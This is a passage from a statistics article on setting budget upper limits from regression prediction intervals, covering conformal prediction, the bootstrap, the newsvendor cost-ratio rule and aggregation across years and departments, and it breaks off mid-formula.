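To check whether one year's error affects the next, the planner has to put the residuals in date order. If one expensive year tends to follow another, perhaps because a costly contract lasts several years, the upper limit is too low after an expensive year and too high after a cheap one. Suppose successive errors have a correlation of 0.6 and one year's cost is 8 above the regression line. The next year's cost will be 4.8 above the line on average and will exceed the 90% limit roughly 23% of the time.

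The table lists the department's costs in order of workload, and neighbouring residuals in it have a correlation of about −0.7. This would be a real pattern only if workload had also risen every year, so that the table was also in date order. In that case, it might mean that bills slip from one year into the next.

If each year's residual is correlated with the previous year's, the forecast can be corrected by adding the correlation times last year's residual to the line's prediction. The remaining scatter is smaller, so the new upper limit is better placed and closer to the forecast. Ten years of data are too few to estimate the correlation well, so a planner should also have some reason to expect it, such as the length of a contract.

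### A model chosen after trying many

You can't tell from the residuals how many models the planner tried before choosing one. Suppose the planner tests twenty unrelated series, such as rainfall and share prices, one at a time as a second predictor. There is a 64% chance that at least one will be statistically significant at the 5% level. The best of the twenty will typically reduce s from 5 to about 3.8, although it has no value for forecasting. This reduction comes from the search, so the upper limit will be too low.

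Hong (2026), in *A new strategy for finite-sample valid prediction of future insurance claims*, calls this the selection effect. The textbook formula assumes that the model doesn't depend on the data, and Hong knows of no satisfactory way to correct the formula when the model does. Chatfield points out that forecasters who search a wide class of models are admitting that they don't know the true one, yet they usually calculate intervals as if they did.

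The department's own data show how little a good fit can settle:

| Model | Sum of squared residuals, in dollar terms | Forecast at 12 | 90% upper limit at 12 | Forecast at 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight line | 200 | 220.0 | 228.9 | 300 |
| Line plus squared term | 196 | 222.8 | 237.4 | 317 |
| Straight line for log cost | 228 | 233.4 | 249.1 | 395 |

All three models fit the past about equally well, but their upper limits differ by up to $20,000. Choosing the lowest limit would be a mistake. Chatfield gives an example in which two models fitted the same series plausibly, but one had much wider intervals. The wider intervals turned out to be more realistic because the series rose sharply at the end of the data.

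The best protection is to choose the model for reasons that don't depend on its fit, such as how the department hires and pays staff. With enough data, the planner can also leave some years out of the search and measure the chosen model's errors on them.

### An uncertain workload

The limit of 228.9 also treats next year's workload as known. If the workload forecast of 12 instead has a standard deviation of 1, independent of the other errors, the variance of the cost forecast has three parts:

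s²(1 + h0) + b² × 1² + (s²/Sxx) × 1² = 40.3 + 100 + 0.3 = 140.6.

The first part is the usual forecast variance, the second comes from the workload error multiplied by the slope b, and the small third part arises because the slope is an estimate. The standard error rises from 6.35 to √140.6, or about 11.9, and the 90% upper limit from 228.9 to about 236.

Workload now accounts for 71% of the variance, so a better forecast of calls would help much more than extra years of cost data. The same effect helps explain why forecasts using other variables don't always beat forecasts from a series' own past, a finding that Chatfield says surprises many people.

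To find the standard deviation, the planner can compare old workload forecasts with the calls that came in. If the department kept those forecasts, a simpler solution is to fit the line to forecast workload instead of actual workload. The residuals then include the usual error in forecasting calls.

### How often intervals contain the outcome

A planner can also estimate coverage by leaving out each year in turn, building the interval from the other nine, and checking whether it contains the missing cost. Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2026), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove that the share of successes approaches the interval's true coverage as the data grow, even when the straight-line model is wrong. In one simulation they fitted a linear model to a curved relation, and both the true coverage of the 95% intervals and the leave-one-out estimate settled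 below 95%. With data on 164 men taking a cholesterol drug, they estimated coverage from half of the men and checked it on the other half, repeating this 1,000 times. For a quadratic fit, the estimate averaged 93.4% and the actual coverage 93.6%.

For the department, the 95% intervals contain all ten left-out costs and the 80% intervals contain eight. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since intervals with a true coverage of 60% would contain at least eight of the ten costs about one time in six. The theorem also assumes that new cases come from the same population as the old ones, so the check provides little evidence about a workload of 12.

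Published forecasts have done worse. In R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow*, the statistician Rob Hyndman reports that 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent observations more weight, may contain only 71% to 87% of later values. If the errors are normal, this means they are 1.3 to 1.9 times as spread out as the model assumes. Correcting for the same shortfall would raise the department's 90% limit from 228.9 to between 231 and 236.

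The M competitions, forecasting contests organised by Spyros Makridakis, compare methods on values that the entrants haven't seen. Makridakis, Hibon and colleagues (1987), in *Confidence Intervals*, examined the 1,001 series of an early contest. The share of observations outside the intervals was close to the stated rate for the data used to fit the models, but much higher for the values being forecast. This held for most series, methods and forecast horizons.

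The explanations are mostly about what the formulas leave out, such as the possibility that the model is wrong or changes over time. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) adds uncertainty about the settings within a model, and Chatfield adds skewed errors and outliers. Chatfield thinks uncertainty in the estimated coefficients usually matters less than using the wrong model, except in short series.

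Prediction intervals don't have to be too narrow. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes a contest that compared 61 methods on 100,000 series and scored their prediction intervals as well as their point forecasts. According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, the two most accurate methods also got their 95% intervals right, the first methods known to the organisers to do so. The developer of the winning method, a hybrid of statistical and machine-learning methods, had 100,000 series to work with, far more data than the department's ten observations.

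These contests mostly tested forecasts of a series from its own past, so their coverage figures don't transfer directly to a regression on workload. However, the sources of error those intervals leave out also affect such a regression. Chatfield keeps the simple formula, avoids very high coverage levels, and states plainly that the formula assumes the future will be like the past. He notes that widening 95% intervals to a realistic size can make them too wide to be useful.

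### Quantile regression and the bootstrap

Some methods, such as quantile regression, need fewer assumptions. Quantile regression fits the upper limit directly, without assuming normal errors or equal scatter. For a 90% limit, it finds the line that minimises the total distance to the observed costs, counting each dollar above the line nine times as much as each dollar below it. Raising the line reduces this total as long as more than a tenth of the costs lie above it, so about 90% end up below. Fitting a separate line for each percentage level lets the limits spread apart as workload grows.

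In the sunglasses example, 89.6% of the 250 shops fell between the lines for the 5% and 95% levels. That is close to the intended 90%, but the method is designed to achieve this on the data it was fitted to. Casual Inference recommends checking coverage on other data as well.

For the department, the 90% line is y = 106 + 9.8x. It passes exactly through the years with 5 and 10 thousand calls, and the other eight costs lie below it. At 12 thousand calls it gives 223.6, which is 5.3 less than the standard formula gives. The difference isn't a saving, because two years determine the whole line and the method adds nothing for the possibility that they were unusual.

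The bootstrap instead uses the residuals themselves as the error distribution:

1. Fit the line and list the residuals.
2. For each past workload, draw a residual at random from the list, putting it back each time, and add it to the fitted cost. This gives ten invented costs.
3. Fit a new line to the invented costs and read off its forecast at 12 thousand calls.
4. Draw one more residual, for next year's scatter, and add it to that forecast.
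5. Repeat thousands of times and take the value that 90% of the results stay below.

Omitting the fourth step gives a range for the regression line, not for next year's cost. Book did this with 255 samples of the radar data and got an 80% range of $14,300 to $18,000 for a 20-foot radar, compared with $11,400 to $20,700 from the exact formula. He then moved each end outward by one residual standard deviation and got $11,600 to $20,700, which is close to the exact range, but he had no general derivation for the adjustment. Drawing the extra residual does the same job and is easier to justify.

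The department's bootstrap limit is about 227, slightly below the formula's 228.9. The bootstrap draws next year's scatter from the ten residuals, which are on average smaller than the true errors. None exceeds 5, so the method can't add more than 5 for scatter. It also assumes that the line has the right shape. Chatfield cites a study of growth curves in which bootstrap intervals were far too narrow, and remarks that researchers tend not to publish such failures.

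### Conformal prediction

Residuals come from data that the line was fitted to. Chatfield describes a 1971 proposal by Williams and Goodman to fit a model to the early part of a series, forecast the next values, and set limits from the errors. Conformal prediction turns this idea into a guarantee. In its simplest form, split conformal prediction, the planner:

1. divides the past years into a fitting group and a held-out group;
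2. fits the line to the fitting group only;
3. subtracts the line's forecast from each held-out cost and ranks the errors;
4. adds a high-ranking error to the forecast for the new year.

With m held-out years, the 90% limit uses the error ranked 0.9 × (m + 1), rounded up, counting from the smallest. With nine held-out years, this is the ninth error, which is the largest.

If the years are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then next year's error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth when grouped with the nine held-out errors. It has a one in ten chance of being the largest, so the limit is high enough at least 90% of the time. This is true even if the errors are not normal or the line is incorrect. A poor line produces large held-out errors and therefore a high limit, but the coverage is still at least 90%.

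The 90% coverage is an average over all the workloads that might occur, so it could be 97% in quiet years and 75% in busy ones. Fadnavis (2026) notes in *Leverage-Weighted Conformal Prediction* that no method can guarantee the stated coverage at every given x for every possible distribution. Part of the unevenness arises because basic split conformal intervals have the same width everywhere, while forecast errors grow with leverage. Fadnavis therefore divides each held-out error by √(1 + h) before ranking, then multiplies the chosen error by √(1 + h0) for the new case. This keeps the average guarantee, and with normal errors and plenty of data the interval approaches the width of the standard formula.

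In simulations with 300 fitting points, 500 held-out points and 30 predictors, ordinary and weighted intervals both averaged 90.0% coverage. When the scatter was constant, weighting cut the gap in coverage between low- and high-leverage cases from 4.5 percentage points to 0.1. On a real data set of computer activity, weighting only reduced the gap from 18.9 points to 18.8. It fell to 7.5 only after Fadnavis also estimated how the scatter varied with the predictors. Weighting by leverage corrects for uncertainty in the fitted line, and most of the unevenness in the computer data evidently had another source.

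Hong's method produces an upper limit, which is what a budget needs, and it doesn't require splitting the data. The forecaster fixes a function of the predictors in advance, subtracts its values from the past costs, ranks the differences and adds a high-ranking one to the function's value for the new case. Suppose head office has long used the rule 90 + 11x, where x is thousands of calls. The department's past costs exceed the rule's values by at most 12, which occurs in the year with 1 thousand calls. The rule gives 222 for next year, and adding 12 makes the limit 234. If the years are exchangeable, the limit will cover next year's cost with probability at least 10/11. The department's own fitted line couldn't serve as the rule, because it depends on the costs being ranked.

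A poorly chosen function raises the limit without reducing its coverage. In one of Hong's simulations, with 50 observations and 3,000 repetitions, three functions gave 90% limits that held 91% or 92% of the time. Compared with the best fixed limit, the average limit was 0.75 times as high with the most suitable function and 1.36 times as high with the least suitable. Predictors may also add little. For one claim from a file of 1,340 car injury claims, the 90% limit was $8,330 using five predictors and $8,090 using none. Hong cautions that a single case can't show which method is better.

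Neither method protects against a change in the trend. If a new contract raises every cost by 10, next year's error comes from a different distribution than the past errors, and the true coverage could be anything. A growing department has a similar problem even without a new contract, because a workload of 12 is higher than any on record. Next year therefore isn't exchangeable with the past ten, and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

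### Why ten years are too few to split

A 90% limit requires at least nine held-out years. That would leave the department only one of its ten years for fitting the line, which takes at least two. A 95% limit requires nineteen held-out years. If the department splits its data evenly, it can add the largest of the five held-out errors to its forecast, but this guarantees only 5/6, or 83%, coverage.

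The result also depends heavily on the split. Fitting the line to the years with odd-numbered workloads gives 105.9 + 9.3x. The largest error among the years with even-numbered workloads is then 5.1, so the limit at 12 thousand calls is 222.6. Fitting the line to the even-numbered workloads instead gives 91.6 + 11x, a largest error of 10.4 and a limit of 234.0. Swapping the two halves therefore changes the budget by more than $11,000. The standard formula, using all ten years, gives an 83% limit of 226.5.

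A related method, the jackknife+, avoids the split by refitting the line with each year left out in turn. Its general guarantee is weaker, though, since an interval built for 90% coverage is guaranteed only 80%.

With nine more years of data, the department could fit the line to ten years and hold out nine, but the limit would still depend on a single error, the largest of the nine. Its coverage would average 90% over many such samples, but would fall below 80% in about 13% of them. Similar departments could provide held-out errors sooner, if their costs vary around the line in the same way. Until then, the department is better off keeping the t-based limit and correcting it for what it knows about overtime and the uncertainty in next year's calls.

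## Choosing the upper limit to budget from

The department's 90% upper limit is 228.9. The department could set aside less money by budgeting from an 80% limit, or run short less often by budgeting from a 95% limit. The right level depends on how harmful a shortfall would be compared with setting aside too much.

If the calls cost more than the budget, the department has to find money mid-year, and may borrow at short notice, cancel work it has already started, or leave calls unanswered. If they cost less, the only harm is usually that the leftover money sat idle for some months. A dollar short therefore often costs more than a dollar left over, which is the reason to budget above the point forecast. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, stresses that a forecast is a belief about the future and a budget is a decision based on it. For example, a firm that forecasts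 demand of 100,000 units may sensibly order 120,000 from its manufacturer.

### The cost-ratio rule

Suppose each dollar of overrun costs a and each unused dollar costs b. The expected cost of a budget B is then

C(B) = a × (expected overrun) + b × (expected unused money),

where both expectations are averages over everything next year's cost might be.

Now add one dollar to the budget. Let p be the budget level, the probability that B will suffice. With probability 1 − p, the actual cost is above B, so the extra dollar reduces the overrun and saves a. With probability p, the extra dollar goes unused and costs b. Adding it is worthwhile as long as a(1 − p) is greater than bp. As the budget rises, p rises too, until the two sides are equal at

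p = a/(a + b).

Calculus gives the same answer. If F(B) is the probability that the cost is no more than B, the derivative of C is bF(B) − a(1 − F(B)), which is zero when F(B) = a/(a + b). The second derivative is (a + b) times the probability density at B, which is never negative, so the solution is a minimum.

The best level depends only on the ratio of a to b. If a dollar of overrun costs nine times as much as an unused dollar, the best level is 90%, which cost analysts call P90. If the two cost the same, the best level is 50%, and the department should budget the median, 220. A chosen level p also implies a ratio, a/b = p/(1 − p). A planner who budgets at P80 treats a dollar of overrun as four times as costly as an unused dollar, and one who budgets at P95 treats it as nineteen times as costly.

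In inventory theory this is the newsvendor rule, named after a newspaper seller who must buy copies before knowing the day's demand and can't sell leftovers the next day. The economist Francis Edgeworth used an early version in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold to meet withdrawals. *Choice under uncertainty* uses the example of a baker whose bagels cost 10 cents to make and sell for $1.50. The baker loses $1.40 in profit for each bagel short and 10 cents for each one left over, and so should aim to meet all demand on 1.40/1.50, or about 93%, of days. If demand averages 500 bagels with a standard deviation of 80, that means baking 618.

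The same costs define a quantile forecast, a value that the outcome should stay below with a stated probability. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the standard way to score one. For a 90% quantile, each dollar the outcome is above the forecast scores 0.9 and each dollar below it scores 0.1, the same nine-to-one weighting as in quantile regression. *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) extends the result to a wider class of losses, in which the costs need not be proportional to the dollar error.

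Gneiting argues that anyone who asks for a single number should say in advance how they will score it. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster gave the true average each day and another always gave 0.05. The second had a slightly lower average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the median minimizes expected absolute error and was far below the average. Head office could make a similar mistake by judging the department's planner on the average gap between budget and actual cost. That gap is 5.6 for a P50 budget and 9.7 for a P90 budget, so the planner would look worse for choosing P90 even when overruns are nine times as costly as underspending by the same amount.

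### What each level buys

To apply the rule to the department, we need the expected overrun at each budget level. The Bayesian reading of the prediction interval supplies a distribution for next year's cost, a t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, centred on 220 and scaled by 6.35. If t is the quantile for level p and f(t) is the height of the standard t curve there, the expected overrun is

6.35 × [f(t) × (8 + t²)/7 − t(1 − p)].

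At 90%, t is 1.397 and f(t) is 0.145, so the bracket is 0.206 − 0.140 = 0.066 and the expected overrun is 0.42. The expected unused money is the expected overrun plus the amount budgeted above 220, or 0.42 + 8.87 = 9.29.

| Budget level | Best when a/b is | Budget | Expected overrun | Expected unused money | Expected cost if a = 9 and b = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 220.0 | 2.81 | 2.81 | 28.1 |
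| 80% | 4 | 225.6 | 0.89 | 6.53 | 14.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 228.9 | 0.42 | 9.29 | 13.1 |
| 95% | 19 | 231.8 | 0.21 | 12.01 | 13.9 |

These overruns are averages over all years, including years with no overrun. At P90, an overrun happens in one year in ten and averages about 4.2 in those years.

As the budget rises, each added dollar cuts the expected overrun by less. Going from P50 to P80 adds 5.6 to the budget and cuts the expected overrun by 1.92, or 34 cents per added dollar. The cut per added dollar falls to 15 cents from P80 to P90, 7 cents from P90 to P95, and about 2.5 cents from P95 to P99, where the budget would be 238.4. When a is 9 and b is 1, an added dollar is worthwhile only if it cuts the expected overrun by at least 10 cents, so the department should stop at P90.

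The expected cost is fairly flat around its minimum. Compared with a budget at P90, a budget at P80 costs about $1,500 more, one at P95 about $800 more, and one at the point forecast $15,000 more. A planner with only a rough idea of a/b can therefore still get most of the benefit, and has little to gain from deliberating between 88% and 92%.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

Software usually reports two-sided intervals, so the upper limit is a higher percentile than the interval's stated level. Google Cloud's *Capacity Planner V1BETA API*, the documentation for a tool that forecasts demand for computing capacity, gives the upper bound of a symmetric 90% interval as the 95th percentile and that of a symmetric 50% interval as the 75th.

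A P90 budget is the top of the two-sided 80% interval, not the top of the department's 90% interval, which runs from 208.2 to 231.8. A budget at level p is the top of a two-sided interval with level 2p − 1, provided the interval leaves equal probability on each side. A P80 budget is therefore the top of a 60% interval, which few programs show unless the user asks for it.

SAS's *Forecasting Step*, from a statistics package's manual, recommends the upper limit when under-predicting carries the greater penalty and the lower limit when over-predicting does. This is the right way to choose between the limits, but the planner still has to choose the interval's level. The usual choice is a two-sided 95% interval. Its upper limit, 234.6 for the department, is the best budget only if a dollar of overrun costs 39 times as much as an unused dollar. If the ratio is nine, budgeting at that limit would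 cost about $2,600 a year more than using a P90 budget.

### Estimating the two costs

Both a and b are costs relative to a budget that turned out exactly right. The department has to pay for the calls in any case, so a is only the extra cost of finding a dollar of overrun late. If the department borrows that dollar, a is the interest and fees. The cost b is only what the organisation loses by tying up a dollar it didn't need.

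Suppose the department covers a shortfall by cancelling work at short notice. Because of cancellation fees and half-finished jobs, it loses $3.00 of value for each dollar it frees. Budgeting that dollar in advance would have taken it from other planned work, where a dollar brings the organisation $1.20 of value, so a is 3.00 − 1.20 = $1.80. An unused dollar comes back at the end of the year, still worth $1.00 but too late for that other work, so b is 1.20 − 1.00 = $0.20. The ratio of a to b is nine, so the best level is 90%.

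The best level is much lower if the department can't get unused money back. Suppose the money comes from a grant, and anything left in December returns to an outside funder. An unused dollar is then worth nothing to the organisation, so b rises to $1.20 and the best level falls to 1.80/3.00, or 60%. The budget drops from 228.9 to 221.7, although neither the forecast nor the cost of running short has changed. Planners can also overlook b altogether where spending rises to meet the budget, because the accounts show no unused money.

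*Choice under uncertainty* notes that in inventory problems, the cost of a surplus is comparatively easy to measure from storage, depreciation and insurance, while the cost of a shortage depends on how customers react. At one mail-order business, the indirect costs of running out, such as losing the customer's later orders, were almost twice the revenue lost on the missing item. Managers who find it daunting to estimate the cost of a shortage sometimes pick a very high level, such as 99.99%. For the department, that would mean a budget of about 261, with about $41,000 unused in an average year. That budget would make sense only if a dollar of overrun cost about 10,000 times as much as an unused dollar.

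A department can also estimate the ratio from its past decisions. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, studied a hospital that had to reserve operating-room time for heart surgery before knowing how long each operation would take. Reserving too much time left the room idle, and reserving too little made the schedule overrun. If the hospital chose its reservations to minimise expected cost, the share of operations that finished within the reserved time gives the cost ratio it used. Similarly, a department whose budgets sufficed in seven of the last ten years has acted as if a/b were 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

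This is only a starting point, because with ten years of data the true share could easily be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and the ratio anywhere from about 0.5 to 14. Olivares and colleagues add that the simple calculation ignores differences between cases in uncertainty and in the cost of errors. Their fuller method estimates the distribution of each operation's length from its characteristics, finds the cost ratio that would justify the time reserved for it, and then relates those ratios to features of the case.

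In "Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model: An Application to Reserving Operating Room Time", Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla found that a hospital put more weight on idle capacity than on overruns and long hours for its staff. They also concluded that overconfidence and conflicting incentives were important causes of the overruns. So a record of past budgets may reflect poor forecasts or the interests of the person who set them, and it isn't proof of what the organisation values.

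A planner's interests can have the opposite effect. If superiors blame the planner for every overrun but never notice unused money, the planner's personal a/b is much higher than the organisation's. Whoever approves the budget should therefore supply the two costs, or at least check them.

### Fixed penalties and ruin

The rule assumes that the cost of an overrun is proportional to its size. Some overruns bring the same penalty however small they are. A department might lose a contract or breach the terms of a loan by going one dollar over. If any overrun costs a fixed amount K, and there is no further cost per dollar, the expected cost is

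K(1 − F(B)) + b × (expected unused money).

Its derivative is bF(B) − Kf(B), where f(B) is the height at B of the probability curve for next year's cost. Now an extra dollar of budget helps only if the actual cost falls between the old budget and the new one.

With a penalty of $200,000 and b = 1, the department's best budget is about 235.6, a level of 98%. The expected cost is then about 19.6, compared with 29.3 at P90. Unlike in the cost-ratio rule, the best level depends on how uncertain the forecast is, so a planner facing a fixed penalty can't choose the level first and calculate the interval afterwards. If the standard error of the forecast doubled, the best level would fall to about 96%, because each extra percentage point would add more to the budget, but the best budget would still rise to about 245.6.

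Penalties can also grow faster than the overrun. The department may be able to absorb a $2,000 overrun by delaying purchases, while a $20,000 overrun would mean layoffs. The planner can then calculate the expected cost of several budgets, using the actual penalty for each size of overrun, and pick the budget with the lowest expected cost.

If an overrun would put the organisation out of business, minimising the expected cost is the wrong goal, because there would be no later years to recover the loss. The planner can instead choose the highest acceptable chance of ruin. A 1% chance each year becomes about an 18% chance over twenty years if the years are independent. The size of the worst overruns also matters. Conditional value-at-risk measures this by averaging the outcomes in the worst cases. In the worst 5% of years, the department's cost would average about 236, or 4.2 above the 95% limit.

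Gneiting proves that no scoring method always gives the best expected score to a correct forecast of conditional value-at-risk, which makes such forecasts hard to compare. Ten years of data also provide almost no evidence about a one-in-a-thousand year, which is a more basic problem for the department. The formula gives a 99.9% limit of 248.6, but that figure depends almost entirely on the assumption of normal errors. Insurance, a credit line agreed in advance or a cap in the supplier's contract would protect the department better than a slightly higher budget.

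### Why the limit should allow for estimated parameters

Inventory research supports budgeting from the t-based limit rather than the normal one. Ritchken and Sankar (1984), in *The Effect of Estimation Risk in Establishing Safety Stock Levels*, considered a seller who orders Christmas trees once a year. A seller who treats the estimated average and standard deviation of demand as exact will run out more often than intended. They proposed a regression-based method that adds stock to allow for the estimation error. *Applications of invariance to estimation of safety stock levels in inventory model* (1999) confirmed that service can be inadequate when the seller ignores this error.

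*On the Calculation of Safety Stocks when Demand is Forecasted* (Prak, Teunter and Syntetos, 2017) extended the method to firms that wait several periods for a delivery. For a single period and a forecast that averages past demands, its limit is the t-based prediction limit for a regression with no predictor.

In one set of simulations, simpler formulas missed the target of avoiding shortages 95% of the time, with a four-period wait for deliveries and a known standard deviation. With eight past demands, a common formula that ignores error in the estimated average achieved only 89%. A better formula, which allows for that error in each period separately, achieved 92%. It still fell short because an estimated average that is too low for one period is too low for all four. Even with 52 past demands, both formulas were about one percentage point short, which means about 20% more shortages than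 intended. The gaps were larger when the standard deviation also had to be estimated.

For the department, the normal shortcut gives a 90% limit of 220 + 1.282 × 5 = 226.4. Its true level is only 83%, so overruns would happen in 17% of years instead of 10%. With a = 9 and b = 1, the expected cost rises from 13.1 to 13.9. The t-based limit takes no more work to use, so the department has no reason to accept even this modest loss.

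The t-based limit still assumes normal errors. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) traces work that doesn't assume a known distribution back to Herbert Scarf in 1958. Scarf assumed that the decision maker knows only the average and the standard deviation, and looked for the choice that does best under the worst distribution with those two values. Here, that choice is a budget (a − b)/(2√(ab)) standard deviations above the average.

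At a ratio of nine, this is 1.33 standard deviations. The department's forecast distribution has a standard deviation of 7.3, slightly more than its scale of 6.35 because the t distribution has heavy tails. Scarf's budget is therefore 229.8, less than $1,000 above the P90 limit. At a ratio of 99, Scarf's budget is about 256, which is about $18,000 above the 99% limit of 238.4. The shape of the distribution therefore makes little difference to a P90 budget but a large one to a P99 budget.

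Scarf's method doesn't protect against a wrong average. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* points out that a short record or changing demand can make both the average and the variance wrong. If overtime raises the department's average cost at 12 thousand calls from 220 to 230, a budget of 228.9 will cover the cost in only about 43% of years. In that case, the planner should correct the forecast for overtime before adding any margin.

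### When a lower budget is better

The upper limit is wasteful when the two kinds of error cost about the same. This could happen if the department can easily postpone work when money is short and other departments have equally good uses for the money it doesn't need. With a = b = 1, the expected cost is 5.6 at P50 and 9.7 at P90, an increase of 73%.

The best budget can be below the point forecast when extra money is cheap to get. Suppose head office covers any overrun for a charge of 5 cents on the dollar, while each dollar tied up in the department's budget delays other work at a cost of 20 cents. The best level is then 0.05/0.25, or 20%, and the budget is 214.4. The department would need extra money in four years out of five, but this would be the cheapest arrangement as long as head office has the money and doesn't penalise the department for asking.

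A small reserve has a milder effect. If the department can draw up to $5,000 at no extra cost, and a is 9 only beyond that amount, the best budget falls from 228.9 to about 224.6. The budget alone would then be enough in about 76% of years, and the budget plus the reserve in about 92%. Several departments can share such a reserve, which makes it even cheaper.

A planner should look into these arrangements before choosing a level, because they may be easier to change than the forecast. A credit line that halves the cost of an overrun, from 9 to 4.5, lowers the best level from 90% to 82%. The credit line saves money in every year the department would otherwise have held a larger margin.

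### Revenue budgets

For revenue, the cautious figure is the lower limit. A government that overestimates revenue has to cut services or raise taxes during the year, while one that underestimates it ends the year with a surplus. If each dollar of missing revenue costs a and each dollar of surplus costs b, the government should budget an amount that revenue will exceed with probability a/(a + b). If the department's figures described revenue instead of cost, and a were nine times b, the department would budget 220 − 8.9 = 211.1.

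*Beyond the Crystal Ball* (Dadayan, 2024) reports that US state forecasters generally lean toward low revenue estimates because they believe overestimates do more harm. Between 2013 and 2023, the median state underestimated its total tax revenue by 3.7%, and 47 of the 50 states had a median error on the low side. In California, an error of three percentage points comes to more than $6 billion.

The size of the lean roughly indicates the cost ratio behind it. The typical state's errors had a standard deviation of 6.5%. If they were normally distributed around a median of 3.7%, revenue would exceed the forecast about 72% of the time, which implies an a/b of about 2.5. That ratio probably overstates deliberate caution, because the biggest underestimates, 11.1% in 2021 and 19.7% in 2022, came when federal stimulus and other temporary factors brought in far more revenue than forecasters expected.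 From 2013 to 2019, the yearly median error ranged from an overestimate of 0.7% to an underestimate of 4.1%.

If states underestimate revenue out of caution, they should underestimate the less predictable taxes by more, because the margin in a prediction limit is a multiple of the standard error. Dadayan's figures fit this. The median underestimate was 1.1% for sales tax (standard deviation 4.9%), 2.4% for personal income tax (7.5%) and 6.2% for corporate income tax (16.6%). But over a longer period, from 1990 to 2023, states tended to overestimate revenue during and shortly after recessions, so their forecasts didn't work as lower limits when states most needed protection.

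Krol (2013), in *Evaluating state revenue forecasting under a flexible loss function*, found that California's forecasts failed the usual tests, which count any persistent bias as a failure because they assume that errors in either direction are equally harmful. When he allowed the harm to differ, he estimated that forecasting too little revenue was less harmful than forecasting too much. The errors then no longer depended on information the forecasters already had, so the low forecasts could be rational. Part of this result is built in, because relative harm estimated from the forecasts tends to justify their average bias. The finding about available information is stronger evidence, because the forecasts could still have failed that test.

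It's less clear whose losses the forecasts reflect. *Consistent underestimation bias, the asymmetrical loss function, and homogeneous sources of bias* (2006) attributes the low forecasts to forecasters themselves losing less from underestimates than from overestimates. Their losses needn't match those of residents, who may pay higher taxes or go without services while a surplus builds up. *Government Forecasts of Budget Balances Under Asymmetric Loss*, which covers several countries, found that agencies under a fiscal rule lose more from overpredicting the balance than from underpredicting it. This asymmetry grew before parliamentary elections, although an election doesn't change what a dollar of deficit costs the public.

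An organisation that forecasts both its costs and its revenue can easily allow for uncertainty twice. Suppose the department earns fees whose forecast has the same standard error as its costs, and the two errors are independent. If the planner budgets costs at the 90% upper limit and fees at the 90% lower limit, the chance of ending the year without a deficit is about 97% rather than 90%. The chance is higher if busy years raise both costs and fees, because the two errors then partly cancel. The department looks for extra money only when it has a deficit, so the planner should forecast the difference between fees and costs and apply the cost-ratio rule once, to that difference.

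## Budgeting for several years or departments at once

The 90% upper limit of 228.9 is for one department in one year. An organisation that budgets for several years or departments could add up their separate limits, but the result is usually more than it needs. The forecast for the total is the sum of the separate forecasts, but the upper limit for the total equals the sum of the separate limits only when the forecast errors are perfectly positively correlated. Otherwise, costs below forecast in some years or departments can offset costs above forecast in others.

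The *Joint Cost Schedule Risk and Uncertainty Handbook* (2014), a guide for US defence and space agencies, gives the example of an invented missile program. The 80% limit for the whole program is $376 million, but the 80% limits of its parts add up to $408 million. For budgets below the average cost, adding up the parts gives a total that is too low rather than too high. The parts' 30% values add up to $254 million, while the 30% value for the whole program is $284 million.

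### Two years from one fitted line

Suppose the department has to set one budget for two years, with 11 thousand calls in the first and 12 thousand in the second. The forecasts are 210 and 220, or 430 in total.

For m future years, the error in the total is the sum of m years' scatter minus the sum of the fitted line's errors. The scatter is independent from year to year, so its variance is mσ². For the line, write each forecast as a + b(x − x̄) again. The m forecasts add up to

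m[a + b(x̄0 − x̄)],

where x̄0 is the mean of the future workloads. This is m times the height of the line at x̄0, so the line's error in the total is m times its error at that one point. Multiplying an error by m multiplies its variance by m². The variance of the total's forecast error is therefore

σ²[m + m²(1/n + (x̄0 − x̄)²/Sxx)].

With m = 1, this is the formula for a single year. For the two years, x̄0 is 11.5 and the bracket is 2 + 4 × (0.1 + 6²/82.5) = 4.145. The standard error is 5√4.145 = 10.18, and the 90% limit for the total is

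430 + 1.397 × 10.18 = 444.2.

The two separate 90% limits add up to 447.3, which is about a 94% limit for the total. Treating the two forecast errors as independent gives a standard error of √(6.06² + 6.35²) = 8.77 and a limit of 442.3, which is too low because its true level is about 87%. The errors have a correlation of 0.35 because both forecasts come from the same estimated line. If the line is too low at 11 thousand calls, it is probably too low at 12 thousand as well.

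Engineers make the same mistake when they estimate energy savings. They fit a line to a building's energy use before a renovation, add up its predictions for the following months, and subtract the building's actual use. SBW Consulting's *Uncertainty Approaches and Analyses for Regression Models and ECAM* criticises an international protocol for combining the prediction errors as if they were independent. In it, the mathematician Josh Rushton derives the same formula as above. The line's error grows in proportion to m, while the scatter grows only with √m, so a common engineering shortcut with a fixed correction factor of 1.26 works only for periods of a certain length.

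For the department, uncertainty in the fitted line accounts for 38% of the forecast variance for one year at 12 thousand calls, and 75% for the total of five such years. Extra years of past data therefore help a multi-year budget more than a one-year budget.

The formula holds only if one year's scatter doesn't carry over into the next. If errors in successive years have a correlation of 0.6, the scatter in the two-year total has a variance of 3.2σ² instead of 2σ². The limit of 444.2 applies only if the department can move money between the two years. If unused money expires in December, the department needs a separate limit for each year.

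### Ten departments

If ten departments like the example each have a forecast of 220 from their own ten years of data, setting each budget at its own 90% limit adds a margin of 8.87 per department, or about 89 in total.

To find the margin for the total, start with the standard deviation of one department's forecast distribution, which is 7.33. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the sum of k errors is

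7.33² × [k + k(k − 1)ρ].

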